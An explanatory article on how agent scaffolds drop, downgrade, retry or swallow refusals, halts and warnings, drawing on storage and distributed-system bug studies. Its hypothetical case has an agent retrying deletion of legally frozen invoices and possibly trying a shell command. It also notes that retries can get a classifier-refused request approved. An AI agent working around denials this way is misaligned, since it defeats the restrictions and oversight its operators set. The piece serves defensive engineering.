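# How Refusals, Halts and Warnings Get Lost in the Software Around AI Agents

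## What a safety signal is and where agent software can lose it

An AI agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text, wrapped in ordinary code that lets it act on other systems. This code, called the scaffold, builds the text the model receives, runs the commands the model requests and decides what happens next. Many developers call it the "harness", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) starts from the confusion the two words cause. Systems with several models or agents also have an orchestrator, the part of the scaffold that divides the work and combines the results.

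A safety signal is a refusal, halt or warning that should change what the system does next. It may come from a model, a tool, an automatic check or a person. The scaffold has to carry the signal to the point where it can take effect, often through several programs by different developers. Common programming habits can cause the scaffold to drop the signal, rerun the refused work or record the signal as something milder. A silent failure occurs when the system then reports success or reports nothing.

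### One turn of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the user's request, and sends it over the network to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

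Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts each pass through this loop as one turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final reply. In Anthropic's example, an agent takes four turns to fix failing tests. It runs the tests in the first, reads two files in the second, edits the code and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth.

A permission check runs after the model makes a tool call and before the tool starts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can write rules that allow or block particular tools. They can also attach hooks, their own functions that inspect a tool call before it runs. If a rule or a hook blocks the call, the tool never starts, and the scaffold returns a rejection message in place of the tool's output. The model then usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

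If the check allows the call, the tool runs, often in a separate process (a running program with its own memory). Codex starts a new process for each shell command and returns the output to the model as a plain string. Other tools run on outside servers. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, covers only the agent's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A denial can therefore come from the scaffold's rules, the operating system or an outside server, and the format of the denial depends on its source.

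There may be more layers of software above the loop. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that in Copilot, a developer's application sends its prompt to a separate command-line program. This program, the orchestrator, calls the model, runs the tools and passes events back to the application. The application can detect a refusal inside the loop only through those events.

### Refusals, halts and warnings

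A refusal is a decision not to do what was asked, made by a model, a tool or a safety classifier (a program that screens requests or outputs for dangerous content). In HTTP, the protocol that programs on the web use to exchange requests and replies, a server can signal a refusal with status code 403. *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines this code to mean that the server understood the request but refuses to fulfil it.

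A halt is an instruction to stop work under way, and it can come from a person, a safety check or another program. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, wraps its calls to the model so that a user can interrupt them. Automatic halts are not always instant. Anthropic's scaffold checks spending against the user's cap only after each model response arrives, so the response that crosses the cap still completes. Any subagents (helper agents started by the main agent) can also spend a little more before they stop.

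A warning is a notice that a result or an action may be wrong or harmful, and it leaves the decision to the receiver. For example, a backup tool might finish its job but report that three files were unreadable. Warnings are the easiest of these signals to lose, because nothing breaks when code ignores them. HTTP once had a Warning header field for information about a message that its status code might not reflect. The field existed for years, but few programs generated it or showed it to users, so IETF's *HTTP Caching* made it obsolete. The loss was small because much of the field's content was available elsewhere in the reply.

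### The forms a signal takes

The same denial looks different depending on where in the system it is.

| Form | A denial in this form | What the receiving code must do to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | A "permission" error interrupts the running function | Catch it and look at its type |
| Exit code | The process ends with a number other than 0 | Read the number |
| HTTP status | The reply carries the number 403 | Compare the number with the known codes |
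| Field in a reply | `isError: true` | Read the field before using the content |
| Plain text | "You may not delete this file." | Interpret the sentence |

No single form can carry a safety signal all the way through agent software. An exception exists only inside one process. When that process ends, its parent gets an exit code and whatever text the process printed. A network reply holds a status code, header fields and a body, and a model receives only what the scaffold writes into its prompt. Function calls, process exits, network replies and prompts are all boundaries, where a signal must be translated to pass on. A programmer must have written each translation and thought of refusals when writing it.

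Small coding choices can determine whether a safety signal is lost. In an example from the Python documentation, a child process exits with code 1. With the setting `check=True`, Python raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. Without the setting, Python stores the 1 in a field of the returned object and the program continues. Some model services return a refusal inside a reply marked as successful, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents, so code that checks only for errors will miss it.

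The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Its *Errors* explains that when a tool's code throws an exception, the protocol's software catches it and sends an ordinary successful reply with `isError` set to true. The model receives only the exception's message, as the text of the reply, so any numeric code the exception carried is lost. Protocol errors go through a separate channel to the host application's code and never reach the model. If a failure is sent through the wrong channel, the party that could have acted on it doesn't see it. One Model Context Protocol proposal would report rejected arguments, such as a flight booking for a date in the past, through the channel the model can see instead of as protocol errors.

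A safety signal in plain text, the last form in the chain, can still be lost. When the prompt is nearly full, the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, so an early "leave the billing folder alone" could be lost. Warnings can also be lost between agents. The main agent receives only a subagent's final response, so a warning the subagent met earlier gets through only if the subagent repeats it there.

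### Four ways to lose "permission denied"

A hypothetical case shows how safety signals can get lost. A company has an agent delete old records from a database. When the agent's delete tool reaches some invoices that the company's lawyers have frozen, the database returns "permission denied: records under legal hold". This signal then passes up through four layers of code.

The lowest layer is the tool's own server, which has one handler for everything that can go wrong:

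```
except AnyError as e: reply(status=503, text=e.message)
```

Status 503 means a service is temporarily unavailable, so the server has downgraded the signal, or passed it on as something less serious. The lawyers' reason is still in the text, but the next program checks the status code.

That program is the scaffold's network client:

```
repeat up to 3 times while reply.status >= 500: reply = send(request)
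```

This is a retry, which means running the same request again after it did not succeed. The database refuses three more times, and no harm follows because repeating the request does not change the result. Other refusals are less consistent. A safety classifier may give different verdicts on the same request, or a check may stop working between attempts, so a retry can get a refused request approved. A fallback, which sends the unsuccessful request to another model, tool or method, carries a similar risk if the substitute lacks the original's restrictions.

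Next comes the code that writes the tool's result into the model's prompt:

```
if reply.status != 200: return "Error: the tool failed"
```

The signal is now diluted, meaning it arrives without the cause or detail needed to act on it. The agent sees only "The tool failed" and not the legal hold that would have given it a reason to leave the invoices alone, so it has a reason to try deleting them some other way, perhaps with a shell command.

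Suppose that the model gives up instead and returns a failed result to the orchestrator:

```
if result.failed: write_to_log(result); start_next_step()
```

The orchestrator has swallowed the signal, meaning that it caught the signal and only logged it. The job finishes, and the user reads that the clean-up is complete. Nobody learns that the invoices are still there, or that the agent tried four times to delete records under legal hold.

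Each of these lines looks reasonable on its own. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) makes the same observation about a real case. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs and wrote up 22 of its silent failures. In one, an evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". It failed because daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's reply included this reason, but one program wrapped the reply in a 502, the next never read the body, and the last kept only the status code and its standard phrase. In another case, a summary swallowed errors by counting only the checks whose status was "fail" and ignoring those whose status was "error", so it reported that every rule held while many of the checks were not working. Wu studied a single system and had no independent reviewers, so the cases are good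 evidence that these losses occur in working agents but poor evidence of how often.

Downgrading is sometimes deliberate. IETF's HTTP standard lets a server hide a forbidden resource by answering 404, "not found", instead of 403. This protects secrets, but the caller cannot tell whether the resource is forbidden or missing. Wu ran into the same ambiguity by accident. During a 60-day failure of a backup job, the operating system was also silently blocking the diagnostic tools, and their empty output was recorded as normal. The fix was to label such blocks explicitly.

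### Why reliability code mistakes a "no" for a fault

Networks drop messages and servers get busy, and the same request often succeeds a second later. Programmers therefore write handlers that keep the work going after anything other than a success, by trying again, using a substitute, or skipping the item. A refusal reaches the same handlers, but unlike a fault, it is a decision about whether the action should happen.

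HTTP uses different status codes for timeouts and refusals. After a 408, which means the server gave up waiting for the request to arrive, a client may repeat the request. After a 403, which means the server refused the request, the client should not automatically repeat it with the same credentials. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, adds that an unchanged request will fail in the same way. A handler that treats all failures alike loses this distinction.

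A related problem arises when the check itself breaks, for example when a permission check has to consult another server and gets no answer. A check that fails open lets the action proceed (`except Timeout: allow()`), and one that fails closed blocks it (`except Timeout: deny()`). Failing open keeps the service running but removes the protection just when something is wrong. In one of Wu's incidents, an automated edit put the same mistake into eight job scripts. In all eight, a fail-open guard caught the resulting error and skipped the new validation step, while every test still passed. According to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, the release candidate of a well-known list of web security risks added a category for mishandled errors, which includes fail-open behaviour.

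### The cost of stopping too often

A scaffold should not stop at every error, because recovering from errors is much of what makes an agent useful. In the Model Context Protocol's example, a model requests a note that does not exist, the tool returns an error that lists the notes that do, and the model tries again with a correct name. Recoverable errors like this are common in ordinary agent work. Failing closed can also let one broken check stop every job that depends on it.

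Refusals can also be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger its safety classifiers, and it offers ways to send a declined request to another model. HTTP also allows a client to retry after a 403 with different credentials. A refusal therefore need not be final, but a scaffold needs to recognise it as a refusal, keep the reason attached, and leave the decision to override it to someone entitled to make it, which none of the four lines of code above does.

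### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence on how often agents lose signals in practice comes from several sources. Bug studies of databases and other distributed systems can identify the exact line that dropped an error and count how often programmers write such lines, but the software they cover has no model in it. Interface documentation shows what a product is designed to do with a refusal, but not whether the developers who build on that product handle the refusal correctly.

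Evidence from agents themselves has different gaps. Execution traces, the step-by-step logs of agent runs, allow comparison across many frameworks, but Wu points out that traces from benchmark tasks mostly reveal failures that ended in unfinished work or wrong answers. Incident records include failures that looked like success at the time, but only those that somebody eventually noticed. Controlled experiments come closest to showing cause because researchers can compare how an agent handles the same task with and without a warning, but the tasks and tools are simpler than those in real use.

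## Bug studies of dropped error signals in storage and distributed systems

When a disk cannot write a block of data, the software that controls it produces an error code, a number that identifies the kind of failure. The code has to pass through the storage driver and the file system to reach the program that was saving the data. A refusal inside an agent similarly has to pass from a tool to the orchestrator. Storage software is much older than agents, and much of its source code is public, so researchers have been able to count the places where it drops an error.

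### Error codes in Linux file systems

For their 2008 paper *EIO*, Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues built a static analysis tool, which reads source code without running it, and used it to examine all the file systems in one version of Linux, plus three major storage drivers. EIO is the Linux error code for a general input or output failure.

The tool starts by mapping which functions call which others. It marks every function that can produce one of 34 common error codes, then follows each code upward for as long as each function returns it to its caller. Where a function stops passing the code on, the tool looks for an `if` statement that tests the code. If it finds one, it counts the error as handled, and otherwise as lost. In nearly all the losses it found, the caller had never stored the code:

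```
err = save_to_disk(); if (err) ...    # the caller checks the code
save_to_disk();                       # the caller drops the code
```

This test counted even an `if` statement with nothing useful inside it as handling the error, yet 1,153 of the 9,022 calls that carried an error code, or 13%, still dropped it. The count excludes 39 cases that the researchers judged harmless because the caller checked a second sign of failure instead. Among the larger file systems, the share ranged from 7% in XFS to 24% in IBM's JFS. In Apple's HFS, 11 of the 14 calls to one set-up function ignored its "out of memory" code. The callers then tried to use memory they had never received, which could crash the system or corrupt data.

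Some kinds of call were much worse than others. In the table, a sync call tells the file system to write changed data to disk, and a wait call pauses until an operation finishes.

| Kind of call in file system code | Calls that carry an error code | Calls that drop it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 603 | 26 | 4.3% |
| Write | 598 | 80 | 13.4% |
| Sync | 236 | 70 | 29.7% |
| Wait | 70 | 27 | 38.6% |

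The dropped read errors all came from reading ahead, where the system fetches data that a program may need later and can fetch it again if the first attempt fails. Dropped write errors are more dangerous because a program can keep running normally after failing to save a file, whereas it usually cannot continue after failing to read one.

The Network File System (NFS), which lets one computer store files on another, had a bug of this kind. A client sends new data to the server, then sends a sync request to make sure the data is on the disk. The server writes the data and the records that describe the files, then waits for both writes to finish. Each of these steps can return an error code, but the server's code ignored all of them. When Gunawi and colleagues made the disk fail on purpose, the client received no error. Careful error handling in the client would not have helped, because the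 server had already dropped the error. The code that repairs a file system after a crash had a similar bug, so a repair that failed to reach the disk looked successful.

About 871 of the 1,153 losses involved functions whose callers dropped the error code more than half the time, so most were not isolated slips. Some are probably safe, such as those in 53 of the 54 calls to a function that unregisters a file system. In other places, programmers left comments showing that they knew about the problem. One in the ReiserFS file system reads "We can't do anything about an error here." According to Gunawi and colleagues, a file system that has no way to recover from a failure tends to ignore the error code. A scaffold could easily ignore a refusal in the same way if its developers never decided what it should do after one.

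File system calls between modules, which are separately organised parts of the system, dropped the error code 15.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% for calls within a single source file. Position in a chain of calls mattered less and had little consistent effect, although the researchers had expected errors to disappear in the middle of long chains. Most boundaries in agent software lie between separate programs, often by different developers, so the figure for calls between modules is probably the closer comparison.

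### How losses could add up over several layers

If a signal has to pass through five layers and each layer passes it on 87% of the time, the chance that it gets through all five is about half (0.87⁵ = 0.498). At the 15.8% loss rate for calls between modules, 42% of signals would get through, and at the 6.2% rate for calls within a file, 73% would.

These calculations are only an illustration. The 13% is a share of call sites in the source code, not a measured probability that an error gets lost. Some call sites run thousands of times a second and others almost never. The multiplication also assumes that losses in different layers are independent, which is unlikely if the same programmers wrote several of the layers.

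The true loss rate could be higher or lower than 13%, because some of the dropped codes were harmless and the tool missed some losses. It did not follow errors that pass between parts of the system through shared memory, could not reliably detect when a later error code replaced an earlier one, and did not track errors that change form on the way. Gunawi and colleagues saw an error move between containers five times on one path, and each move could downgrade or dilute the signal.

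### Errors that programs caught and then mishandled

In the Linux code, the usual mistake was failing to check for the error. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) found instead that programmers of distributed systems, which spread data or computation over many machines, had checked for almost every error but then handled it badly.

Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled 198 failures from the bug trackers of the databases Cassandra and HBase, the data store Redis, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS) and the data-processing framework Hadoop MapReduce. They included only serious failures from 2010 or later and filtered out those that developers had probably found in testing. Two people examined each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

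Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had explicitly signalled a non-fatal error, and the code that received the signal mishandled it. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures. All of these systems have ways to survive the loss of a machine, so a single fault rarely takes down the whole system unless the code that should handle it is also wrong.

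| What went wrong | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler contained a "TODO" or similar note in place of finished code | 2% |
| The handler had another mistake that any test of it would have exposed | 23% |
| The handler had a complex bug | 34% |
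| The failure had another cause | 8% |

The 92% figure does not mean that most mishandled errors end in catastrophe. Users report failures but have no reason to report the many errors that code handles correctly. There are also only 48 cases, and 21 of them come from HBase. An older study of IBM's MVS operating system, which Yuan and colleagues cite, attributed 36% of high-impact failures to faulty recovery, so the share varies widely between systems.

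In the 25% of cases at the top of the table, the handler swallowed the error. All but one of these handlers logged it, but people can easily overlook a log entry. Even when the researchers reproduced failures with as little activity as possible, the median failure produced 824 log messages.

Java, the language of four of the five systems, forces programmers to catch many kinds of exception. Yuan and colleagues think this is one reason so few errors went unchecked. But code with a useless handler still compiles. When the researchers ran their bug-finding tool on its own code, they found five empty handlers, which they had added only to make the code compile. Python and JavaScript, both common in agent software, do not force programmers to catch exceptions, so developers who use them can leave errors unchecked as well as write empty handlers.

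### Two handlers and their fixes

HBase stores a table in pieces called regions. When a table grew past a set size, HBase removed the old region from its index and then tried to create smaller ones. In simplified form:

```
remove_old_region_from_index()
try: create_new_regions()
except AnyError: log("split failed")
```

In the reported failure, an unreliable file system caused an exception during the split. The handler logged the exception and the program continued. The old region was gone from the index and no new ones had replaced it, so users lost data. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry the split.

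The HDFS failure came from a handler that did too much. In HDFS, storage machines register with a central machine called the namenode:

```
try: register_with_namenode()
except AnyError: exit()
```

The developers had meant the exit only for a storage machine with an incompatible version of the software, but the handler caught every kind of exception. When a glitch in the namenode caused a different error, every storage machine shut down and the whole cluster failed. This is the opposite of downgrading, because the code treated a temporary fault as fatal. The fix was to catch that error separately and retry. Yuan and colleagues point out that the handler still catches everything else, so a new kind of error could bring the cluster down again.

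Retrying made sense in both cases because the errors were faults that might clear up, although retry code has bugs of its own. Retrying would be wrong for the invoices under legal hold. These bugs caused outages or lost data, and the remedy was to complete the work, whereas when software loses a refusal, the harm may be that the work gets completed. The bug studies are therefore good evidence of how code mishandles signals, but they contain no count of unsafe actions that followed.

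HDFS also made intact data unreadable because it acted on a false warning. A client with faulty memory reported that almost every block it read was corrupt. The namenode recorded the copies as bad without checking them, so other clients could no longer read them. An agent system that accepts every warning unchecked could fail in the same way, so some warnings need to be checked before the system takes a step that is hard to undo.

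In the "TODO" case, programs that depended on MapReduce's resource manager should have shut down and cleaned up after themselves when it restarted. The handler only logged the event, because its author had put off writing the code that would, in effect, have halted them. On one production cluster, the user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to stop the programs still running.

Programmers sometimes leave a handler empty because they believe the error cannot occur. One HBase handler contained only the comment "Will never happen". The error could happen when a number grew too large for the computer to store, and ignoring it could have lost data.

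### When the monitor shows a healthy system

The people who run a system can also miss an error because their monitoring measures the wrong thing. In 2017, Peng Huang and others described gray failure, in which part of a system is failing while its checks still report that it is healthy. Wu restates their definition as a difference between the application's view and the observer's view. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a machine with one faulty processor core. The machine answers network pings and its health check returns HTTP status 200 (success), but the programs that depend on it become extremely slow.

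Huang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*, describe two such failures in ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed systems use to coordinate their work. A ZooKeeper cluster's leader exchanges regular "heartbeat" messages with the other machines to show that it is running. In one incident, the heartbeats continued even though clients could not write any data. Timed-out requests were piling up in Cassandra, which was using the cluster, but the heartbeat monitor did not check clients for signs of failure.

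The other incident began with a damaged network packet that gave the wrong length for a piece of text. ZooKeeper tried to reserve enough memory for that length and ran out. The resulting exception ended the thread that prepared incoming requests. (A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside its other parts.) The thread before it in line was still working, and its code looked safe:

```
try: next_step.process(request)
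except ProcessingError: log("unable to process request")
```

But `process` only put the request in a queue and returned immediately, so the call succeeded every time, even though nothing was taking requests out of the queue. An error would have appeared only when the queue was full, and the queue could hold more than two billion requests. Heartbeats continued, so the cluster did not choose a new leader.

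Huang and colleagues found queues in several distributed systems where a successful call shows only that the queue accepted the request. An orchestrator that gives work to agents through such a queue would also get an immediate success response. If an agent later refused the task, the refusal would need a separate way back to the orchestrator.

Even when a program receives an error from a failing component, it often handles the error without reporting the failure elsewhere. It may retry, use an old stored result or exit. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from a normal principle of software design, that each component should hide its internal details and handle its own recovery. The same principle could lead a careful developer to build a tool that works around a warning and returns a result that doesn't mention it.

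To test whether callers hold useful evidence of failures, the researchers changed several systems so that each component reported the errors it encountered in others. They reproduced 15 real gray failures, and these reports revealed every one in less than 7 seconds. The existing detectors caught only one, after 86 seconds. Because the researchers chose the 15 cases, the result does not show what share of all gray failures the reports would catch. The reports could also be wrong. When many machines in a ZooKeeper cluster were overloaded, their reports attributed their own delays to the leader, and the system wrongly marked the leader as unhealthy.

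### Failures between systems that each work correctly

A signal can also change meaning between two programs when neither has a bug. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied such failures in cloud software. They counted only cases where each system followed its own specification but the two specifications were incompatible.

They began with 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and attributed 11 of them (20%) to such mismatches. These 11 incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours. In one, a monitoring program that Google had removed from service reported a usage of 0 for the system that handles user identities. The zero meant that there was no measurement, but it looked the same as a measured zero. Another program, which sets resource limits, treated it as an expected load of zero and cut the system's allowance. The outage spread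 to YouTube and Gmail.

Public incident reports rarely include code, so Tang and colleagues also searched the bug trackers of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They found 1,428 serious issues that mentioned more than one of the systems, read a random sample of 360, and identified 120 failures caused by mismatches between systems. About half (61) involved the data the systems exchanged, 39 involved configuration or monitoring, and 20 involved tasks such as scheduling and allocating machines.

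In one of the data failures, HDFS gave compressed files a size of -1 to signal that the usual size did not apply. Spark, a data-processing system, treated -1 as an invalid size because it required every file size to be zero or more, so its jobs failed on compressed files. The developers changed Spark to accept -1, but any other program that reads files from HDFS could still fail in the same way. Of the 115 failures that developers fixed in code, 46 had fixes like this one, which added a check or an error handler and left the mismatch in place.

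Configuration matters for safety because settings often restrict what a program can do. In 18 of the 30 configuration failures, one system silently ignored or overrode settings meant for another. In one case, the part of Spark that connects to the Hive database ignored the settings for Kerberos, a system that checks the identity of users and programs. An administrator could set a rule correctly without affecting the program that was supposed to follow it.

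The remaining nine management failures involved monitoring, and some of them caused failures to be reported as successes. The Apache Spark bug report *spark on yarn reports success even though job fails* describes a job that failed because its output folder already existed. YARN, the program that assigns machines to jobs, reported that the job had succeeded. This is closer to a lost refusal than most of the bugs in these studies, because the job stopped under a rule against using an existing folder.

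In another Apache Spark bug report, errors were lost at a process boundary. The program that supervised each job treated an exit call as a sign of success. Python jobs always ended with an exit call, even after an error, so the supervisor marked all of them as successful. A failure could also be lost one level higher, in the command that starts a job. Apache Spark's *The exit code of spark-submit is still 0* reports that this command returned 0, the code for success, after the job had failed, so scripts that ran it could not detect the failure.

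Ordinary testing misses many of these problems because each project mostly tests its own code. Tang and colleagues found that only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check whether parts of the software work together, involved another system. They then wrote their own tests, which passed data between Spark and Hive in different ways, and found 15 mismatches. In seven of them, the response to an error depended on which interface the program used. For example, when a number had too many digits, one Spark interface raised an exception, but another replaced the number with an empty value and raised no error, so a program using it would get no signal that Spark had rejected its data.

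The 120 failures probably don't reflect how often systems fail silently. Eighty-nine of them involved a crash or a similarly visible failure, and Tang and colleagues warn that people are more likely to notice and report such cases. Wu's collection of agent incidents has the opposite bias. It contains only silent failures, because visible crashes were treated as routine work and not written up.

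## Studies of retry code that repeats denied or cancelled work

Developers fixed the HBase and HDFS bugs described above by adding a retry, but retry code can also repeat work that a server has denied or a user has cancelled. The most detailed evidence comes from *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024), which sorts 70 bugs in retry code by cause.

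### Seventy retry bugs in eight Java systems

The bugs come from Elasticsearch, HBase, Hive, Kafka, Spark and three parts of Hadoop. Stoica and colleagues searched the projects' bug trackers for words such as "retry" and "resubmit". They kept reports from April 2018 to November 2023 that developers had accepted as valid and either fixed or written a patch for. They then read the discussion and code behind each one.

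| What the code got wrong | Bugs | Share | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to retry | 25 | 36% | Wrong rule about which errors to retry (17), retry missing or disabled (8) |
| When to retry, and how many times | 23 | 33% | Missing or broken limit on attempts (13), no delay between attempts (10) |
| How to retry | 22 | 31% | Remains of the failed attempt not cleared away (12), jobs tracked wrongly (8), other (2) |

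Of the 17 bugs with a wrong rule, nine retried errors that could not clear up and eight failed to retry errors that could. Retrying less often in all cases would therefore fix some bugs of the first kind but cause more of the second.

Stoica and colleagues describe four of the nine that involved a denial or a cancellation, but they do not report how many did in total. Their sample cannot be used to estimate how often retry code makes this mistake, and it excludes reports that developers never resolved. One unresolved report, Apache's *MAPREDUCE 6498*, describes a client that retries forever after a server denies it access to a job.

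### Permission failures that clients retried

Java groups exceptions into families, and code that handles a family also handles every member of it. The `IOException` family includes many network faults, but it also includes `AccessControlException`, which signals a permission failure.

In the bug HADOOP-16580, Hadoop's retry policy covered the whole family. A user without valid credentials for Kerberos, the identity-checking system, got a permission failure, and the client treated it as something to retry. Apache's *FailoverOnNetworkExceptionRetry does not wait when failover on certain exception*, a report on a different bug in the same policy, quotes the relevant lines. In simplified form:

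```
if error is IOException and error is not RemoteException:
    if call_is_safe_to_repeat: return FAILOVER_AND_RETRY
```

Failover here means switching to another server. The policy made an exception for one member of the family, but not for permission failures. Apache's *HADOOP 16580* proposed adding them as a separate case, which amounts to one more line before the others:

```
if error is AccessControlException: return FAIL
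```

In HADOOP-16683, the programmers had already remembered permission failures, and their loop stopped when it caught one. However, other parts of Hadoop sometimes wrapped the permission failure in a more general exception. Wrapping means putting one exception inside another, often to add context, and the outer exception's type then hides the inner one. This version simplifies Stoica and colleagues' own condensed code:

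```
repeat up to max_attempts times:
    try: return get_response(connect(url))
    except AccessControlException: break
    except HadoopException as e:
        if e.cause is AccessControlException: break    # the fix
    except ConnectException: pass
    sleep(1 second)
return null
```

Before the fix, the code tried again when a permission failure was wrapped in another exception. The fixed code checks inside the outer exception. In this condensed version, the function still returns an empty value after a permission failure, which indicates that there was no response but doesn't give the reason.

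Hadoop's developers repeatedly had to deal with clients that retried after a denial. Apache's *HADOOP 14982* describes missing credentials that reached the retry handler as a connection error. The client switched to an inactive server, failed there, returned to the active one and repeated the cycle. The reporter suggested that the handler check whether missing credentials had caused the connection error. Developers resolved that report, then one about permission failures and another about permission failures wrapped in other errors. Later, a change restored an older retry policy for some clients of YARN, Hadoop's job scheduler. Apache's *YARN 11249* warns that those clients would now retry permission failures for 15 minutes.

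None of these reports describes a retry that got a forbidden request approved. Stoica and colleagues list slower jobs and unresponsive programs as the harm from the nine bugs. Users can also lose the reason for the denial. A support article by sivaprasad.cs (2022), *Connection retries take a long time to fail*, describes users of the Databricks data platform querying a remote table that they have no permission to read. The query can take ten minutes or more to fail, and the error message then reports a connection timeout. A person or an agent who reads that message has reason to check the network or try again later rather than ask for permission.

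### Cancelled jobs that ran again

Retrying cancelled work does more direct harm than retrying a denied request, because the server has no rule against the work and may carry it out. In Elasticsearch, users can submit analysis jobs that save their results at intervals. In the bug Elasticsearch-53687, the code that saves these results treated a cancellation as a recoverable error, so after a user cancelled a job, the code kept trying to save the results indefinitely.

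HIVE-23894 involved a queue of tasks. A worker took a task from the queue and ran it, and if the task ended with any exception, the worker put it back. Cancelling a task also ended it with an exception, so the worker submitted the cancelled task again. The fix added a condition:

```
task = queue.take()
try: task.execute()
except AnyError:
    if not task.is_shutdown: queue.add(task)    # the fix added the condition
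```

The task had a field that recorded the cancellation, but the worker never checked it. A scaffold that keeps its agents' tasks in a queue could fail in the same way when a user halts one of them.

Software can also respond to a cancellation with advice to try again. In Apache's *Unable to cancel certain queries [Spark Branch]*, a user cancelled a Hive query almost as soon as it started. Hive logged "Failed to submit Spark work, please retry later", although the underlying exception was an interruption wrapped in an `IOException`. A program that followed the message would have restarted the query the user had just cancelled.

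### How the reason gets lost before the retry decision

In these cases, the code that decided whether to retry was separate from the code where the error arose, and it decided by the broad category of the error. Stoica and colleagues found the same separation in Kafka, where one class sends a message and another handles the response. The response can carry any of 74 error codes, and the developers had left one recoverable code off the list of errors to retry.

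A server can report a denial as a more general error. Apache's *YARN client will still retry for many times on failover* describes a user who submitted a job to a queue reserved for someone else. The server rejected the job but raised a plain `IOException`, and the client retried many times. Adding `AccessControlException` to the client's list of exceptions not to retry would not have fixed this, because the server had already replaced that exception with `IOException`.

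Sometimes a programmer has no way to tell retry code that a request was denied. Hadoop's driver for Azure storage lets outside developers supply code for obtaining access tokens. According to Apache's *HADOOP 16340*, the driver's retry loop stopped early for only one type of exception, and Hadoop's access rules prevented outside code from creating it. If the token code raised an ordinary "access denied" exception, the driver kept retrying until it reached its limit. Developers who add tools to an agent could face the same problem if the scaffold's retry code has no error type for a refusal.

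Code that combines several results can also discard a correct decision. Apache's *HDFS 14134* explains that Hadoop's handler combines the retry decisions for all of a client's requests and ranks a decision to switch servers and retry above a decision to fail. An orchestrator that combined its agents' results this way would let one agent's timeout override another agent's refusal.

Even a correct list of errors can go out of date. HBase relies on the coordination service ZooKeeper. An upgrade to ZooKeeper's library introduced a new temporary error, which HBase's developers did not add to their retry rule for more than a year. A new kind of refusal from a model service or tool could go unnoticed for as long.

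The effect of an outdated list depends on the default. Kafka's handler retried only the errors on its list, so the missing code caused a failure that a retry could have prevented. Hadoop's policy retried most errors in the family unless a programmer had excluded them, so the missing exclusion caused it to retry after a denial. For actions that could do harm, Kafka's default is safer, although it will sometimes stop work over a temporary fault.

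### Why tests rarely catch these bugs

The eight systems that Stoica and colleagues examined all have thousands of unit tests, which are short automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Only about 0.1% to 0.5% of these tests could inject a temporary error, and most of those checked only that an exception reached the right handler, not what the retry code did next.

Stoica (2025), *Principles and Tool Support for Detecting Latent Bugs in Modern Software Systems*, reports that about 10% of unit tests on average (4% to 27%, depending on the system) run code that contains a retry. The retry almost never happens, because nothing fails during a normal test. In about a tenth of these tests, developers had also cut the maximum number of attempts to two, one or none, which hides problems that appear only after many attempts.

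Stoica and colleagues built a bug finder, WASABI, that injects errors into existing tests. To find a retried denial this way, someone must also specify which errors the program should retry, because the injected error alone cannot show whether a retry is appropriate. A test of a forbidden request would usually check that the request fails. Unless the test also counted attempts, it would pass whether the client had sent the request once or 20 times.

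### Repeating an action that already took effect

Retrying can also repeat an action that succeeded the first time. Suppose a program asks a payment service to charge a customer and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, the reply may have been lost after the charge went through, or the service may still be processing the charge. If the program retries in either of the last two cases, the customer may pay twice.

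An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but adding a £50 charge is not. Services can make a charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the client sends with the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without charging again.

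Ordinary retry code does not always stay within this limit. An Apache bug report on the database engine Impala describes a data-changing statement that ran again after a server became unreachable. The reporter believed that the developers had meant to exempt such statements from automatic retries, and found no tests for this. When HBase failed partway through creating a set of files, its retry also failed because the files from the first attempt were still there.

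Li (2026) tested this problem in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by running agents on six simulated services, making some requests fail, and keeping a hidden record of every action that took effect. In one experiment with four models, software between the model and the services retried timeouts, server errors and rate limits up to three times without reporting the retries to the model. With these hidden retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The stronger models usually checked whether an action had taken effect before repeating it themselves, but the hidden retries created duplicates before the model received any result.

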